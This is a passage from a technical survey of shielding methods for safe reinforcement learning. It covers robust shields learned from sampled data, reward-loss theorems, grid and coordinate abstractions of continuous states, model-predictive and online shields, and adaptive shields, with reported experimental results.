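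| Recorded deliveries | 95% interval for the jam probability | Highest allowed probability of the optional delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.3% to 21.8% | none; even the medicine may exceed the limit |
| 100 | 4.9% to 17.6% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 8.2% to 12.0% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 9.4% to 10.6% | 99% |

The interval contains the true value with 95% confidence, and if it does, the robot fails in at most 20% of runs. If an operator repeated the whole procedure many times, including the data collection, up to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 24% of runs could fail.

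Larger models contain more unknown probabilities, so the interval estimated for each one must have a smaller chance of being wrong. If the designer wants 95% confidence overall and the model has 1,000 uncertain transitions, each interval can have at most a 0.00005 probability of being wrong.

Intervals cannot rule out an outcome that never occurred in the data. The usual solution is to assume that every possible outcome has at least some known minimum probability. The solver then adds up the lower ends of the intervals for all outcomes it has seen. If the sum is above 1 minus that minimum, there is no room for another outcome, and the solver can treat the list as complete. With a minimum of 1%, 368 clear roads in a row would be enough to exclude jams. But if one road in ten jams, excluding a third outcome takes about 14,000 deliveries, because the uncertainty about the first two leaves room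 for it.

### What the theorems promise about safety and reward

The safety theorem covers every policy that obeys the shield. If the true probabilities lie within the learned ranges, the policy's risk is at most the limit during and after training, and the shield always leaves the agent at least one allowed choice.

The theorem bounds how much less reward the best shielded policy can get than the best safe policy for the true model. The proof takes any policy that is safe in the true model and repairs it in two steps.

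1. The agent follows the policy for T steps and then switches to the policy that the learned model rates as safest. Let η be the largest distance between a true distribution and any distribution in its learned range, and let Δ be the largest difference between the lowest achievable risks in the two models. In the worst case, the learned model then rates the policy as riskier than it really is by at most Tη + Δ.
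2. Before the run, the agent decides at random whether to use a more cautious policy instead, one whose risk is below the limit by some margin κ. A probability of (Tη + Δ)/(κ + Tη + Δ) is enough to bring the average risk back to the limit.

If no reward is larger than Z and the discount factor is γ, the loss is therefore at most

(2Z/(1 − γ)) × [γᵀ + (Tη + Δ)/(κ + Tη + Δ)],

for whichever T makes this smallest, plus a term that vanishes if the solver computes the lowest risks exactly. As the samples increase, η and Δ tend to zero and so does the bound.

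The bound is loose for realistic amounts of data, though. With γ = 0.9, κ = 0.1 and η = Δ = 0.001, the best choice of T is 27, and the possible loss is 5.5Z, more than half of the 10Z that no policy's total reward can exceed. For a jam probability near 10%, reaching even η = 0.001 would take several hundred thousand samples of a single action. The theorem is better read as a proof that the loss eventually disappears.

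### How robust shields performed

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested robust shields on two versions each of a video buffer, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man. The models used for shielding had between 225 and 4,950 states. The full problems can be much larger. One version of the video buffer has 44,440 possible observations, but its shielding model needs only 2,222 states because it leaves out the buffer level, which affects only the reward. The Pac-Man models leave out the coins, as in the previous section.

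Ignoring part of the state doesn't affect safety here, but the theorem on reward then also requires that the shield's observations and the actions together determine the rest of the state. Pac-Man's coins meet this condition because his path determines which ones are left. The video buffer gains and loses packets at random, so the theorem does not cover that version.

The researchers drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state and compared robust shields with shields that used either the exact model or the observed frequencies. The robust shields met the required safety level at every sample size where the program could build one. With few samples, agents with robust shields earned little, and in the harder version of Pac-Man no robust shield existed. With many samples, their rewards came close to those under the exact model. Agents with shields based on observed frequencies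 often earned more but frequently broke the safety requirement at small and moderate sample sizes.

Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to confirm a 99% requirement, so the assurance must come from the proof. The samples came from a simulator that could try every action in every state, including dangerous ones. At 20,000 samples per action, a video buffer with 1,040 states and two actions needs about 42 million samples. A robot collecting this data on real roads would fall below its reward threshold many times before it had a shield.

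### Continuous states on a grid

A finite graph is already an approximation if the real state consists of continuous quantities such as positions, speeds or voltages. The usual method is to divide the state space into cells and play the game on the cells. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) adds a move from one cell to another whenever some state in the first can reach the second in one step. The agent chooses an action, and the environment chooses among the resulting moves.

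A strategy that is safe on the cells is then also safe for the real system, because the real next state always lies in a cell that the environment could have chosen, and the strategy is safe for every such choice.

The approximation can make a safe system look unsafe. One example in the paper is an object that circles an obstacle without touching it. On a coarse rectangular grid, each cell near the obstacle contains some state whose next position falls in an unsafe cell, so the solver marks that cell as unsafe too. This continues outwards until the solver has marked every cell as unsafe.

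Smaller cells help but quickly become too many. Brorholt and colleagues change the coordinates instead. If the grid measures the object's angle and its distance from the centre, the distance never changes and the marking doesn't spread. They prove that safety still carries over to the original system, and they tried the method on three models:

| Model | Cells before | Cells after | Time before | Time after |
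|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite among obstacles | 176,400 | 27,300 | 161 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 900 | 400 | 0.5 s | 0.2 s |

The proof assumes that the graph contains every possible move between cells. The program finds these moves by sampling states in each cell, which can miss some. A method that reliably finds all of them took 41 hours for the bouncing ball, while sampling took 19 minutes. The guarantee also covers only the moments when the controller acts, so the satellite could in principle hit an obstacle between those moments.

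In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) avoid the grid by writing the safety rules and the robot's equations of motion as a logical formula. Before deployment, a program checks that every situation has at least one action that satisfies the rules. At run time, the shield replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. The check assumes that the equations, or at least the parts that affect safety, are exact and contain no randomness. In their tests, a navigation robot without a shield reached its target in 98.1% of runs but still collided in 1.2%.

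### Simulating a way out

A model-predictive shield checks actions by simulation, so it needs no table or grid. The designer supplies a backup policy, such as braking to a halt. Before each action, the shield simulates that action followed by a fixed number of steps of the backup policy. If the simulation ends in a state where the agent can stay safely forever, such as standing still, the shield allows the action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over. If the agent starts in a state from which the backup policy can bring it to safety, it will always be in such a state.

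This proof requires a simulator that predicts every next state exactly. A single simulation wouldn't be enough for the delivery robot, because the road may be clear or jammed, and the shield would have to check both cases.

Backup policies also tend to interfere with the agent's task. A robot that brakes in front of every obstacle is safe but may never reach its goal. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) replace the braking with a planner that searches for the most rewarding sequence of actions after which the backup policy would still work. They prove that, given enough search time, the average reward lost in such recoveries is at most proportional to γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor and n is the number of steps the planner looks ahead.

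The planner was tested with n = 5 on 13 problems with continuous states. On the eight problems with moving obstacles, the shield intervened an average of 24.7 times per episode, compared with 124.1 for the ordinary version. Each planned step took about 0.4 seconds, which may be too slow for a fast vehicle.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) replaces the exact simulator with a model learned from data, which predicts each next state with a margin of uncertainty. The shield simulates a region of likely states at each step instead of a single path. If every region is safe and one of them lies within a set that the backup policy never leaves, the agent can recover up to a small chosen error, with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem assumes that the model's margins are accurate and that the true distribution has no significant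 skew or heavy tails. The paper reports that these assumptions generally held in its experiments, but for a new system, a designer can only test them.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, also compute safety at run time, but with probabilities. While a robot drives down a corridor, their shield calculates how risky each action at the next junction will be over the following k steps. This makes very large environments manageable, because the shield analyses only the situations that come up. The computation has no guaranteed time limit, so the agent must be able to wait for it to finish. Since the shield ignores everything after k steps, it can let the agent reach a position where every action is dangerous.

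In most of one study's tests on the computer game Snake, policies trained with a shield were less safe after it was removed than policies trained without one. Carr and colleagues found the opposite, so removing a shield after training is risky.

### Shields that learn while the agent runs

If no simulator is available, the agent has to collect the data itself, preferably under a shield. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The program counts the transitions the agent experiences and computes a new shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no action qualifies, it allows those that are nearly as safe as the safest one.

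A cautious shield of this kind blocks actions it has no data about, so the agent never tries them and never collects that data. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and pick any action at random. When they confined this exploration to actions the shield allowed, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test problems.

The table gives the results for their standard settings, averaged over 100 repetitions:

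| Problem | States | Unsafe episodes under the final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 1,665 | 8.3% |
| Ant walking round a predator | 400 | 4.5% |
| Field with sinkholes | 400 | 3.6% |
| Choice between a safe and a risky road | 202 | 0.0% |
| Checkpoints near a gravity well | 2,000 | 3.9% |

Without a shield, 40.1% of episodes were unsafe on the problem with two roads and 99.2% near the gravity well. The shield improved these rates greatly, but the improvement is measured rather than guaranteed. Only one of the paper's three methods for estimating probabilities has a proven error bound for finite data, and the standard settings use a different one. The random steps bypass the shield. The shield also checks each action separately without tracking past risk, which Heck and colleagues showed does not bound the total risk.

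The results also depend heavily on how far the shield looks ahead. Near the gravity well, extending the lookahead from 6 steps to 200 reduced unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2. In the two-road problem, the agent took the risky road at every lookahead up to 75 steps and the safe road from 100 steps on.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses one batch of data to propose a larger set of states in which the agent can probably remain safe, and a separate batch to test the proposal. The shield enforces only what passes this certification test. If the same data served both purposes, the lucky samples that enlarged the set could also confirm it. The method has to start from a shield that is already safe, so the designer still needs some reliable knowledge of the system before the agent first acts.
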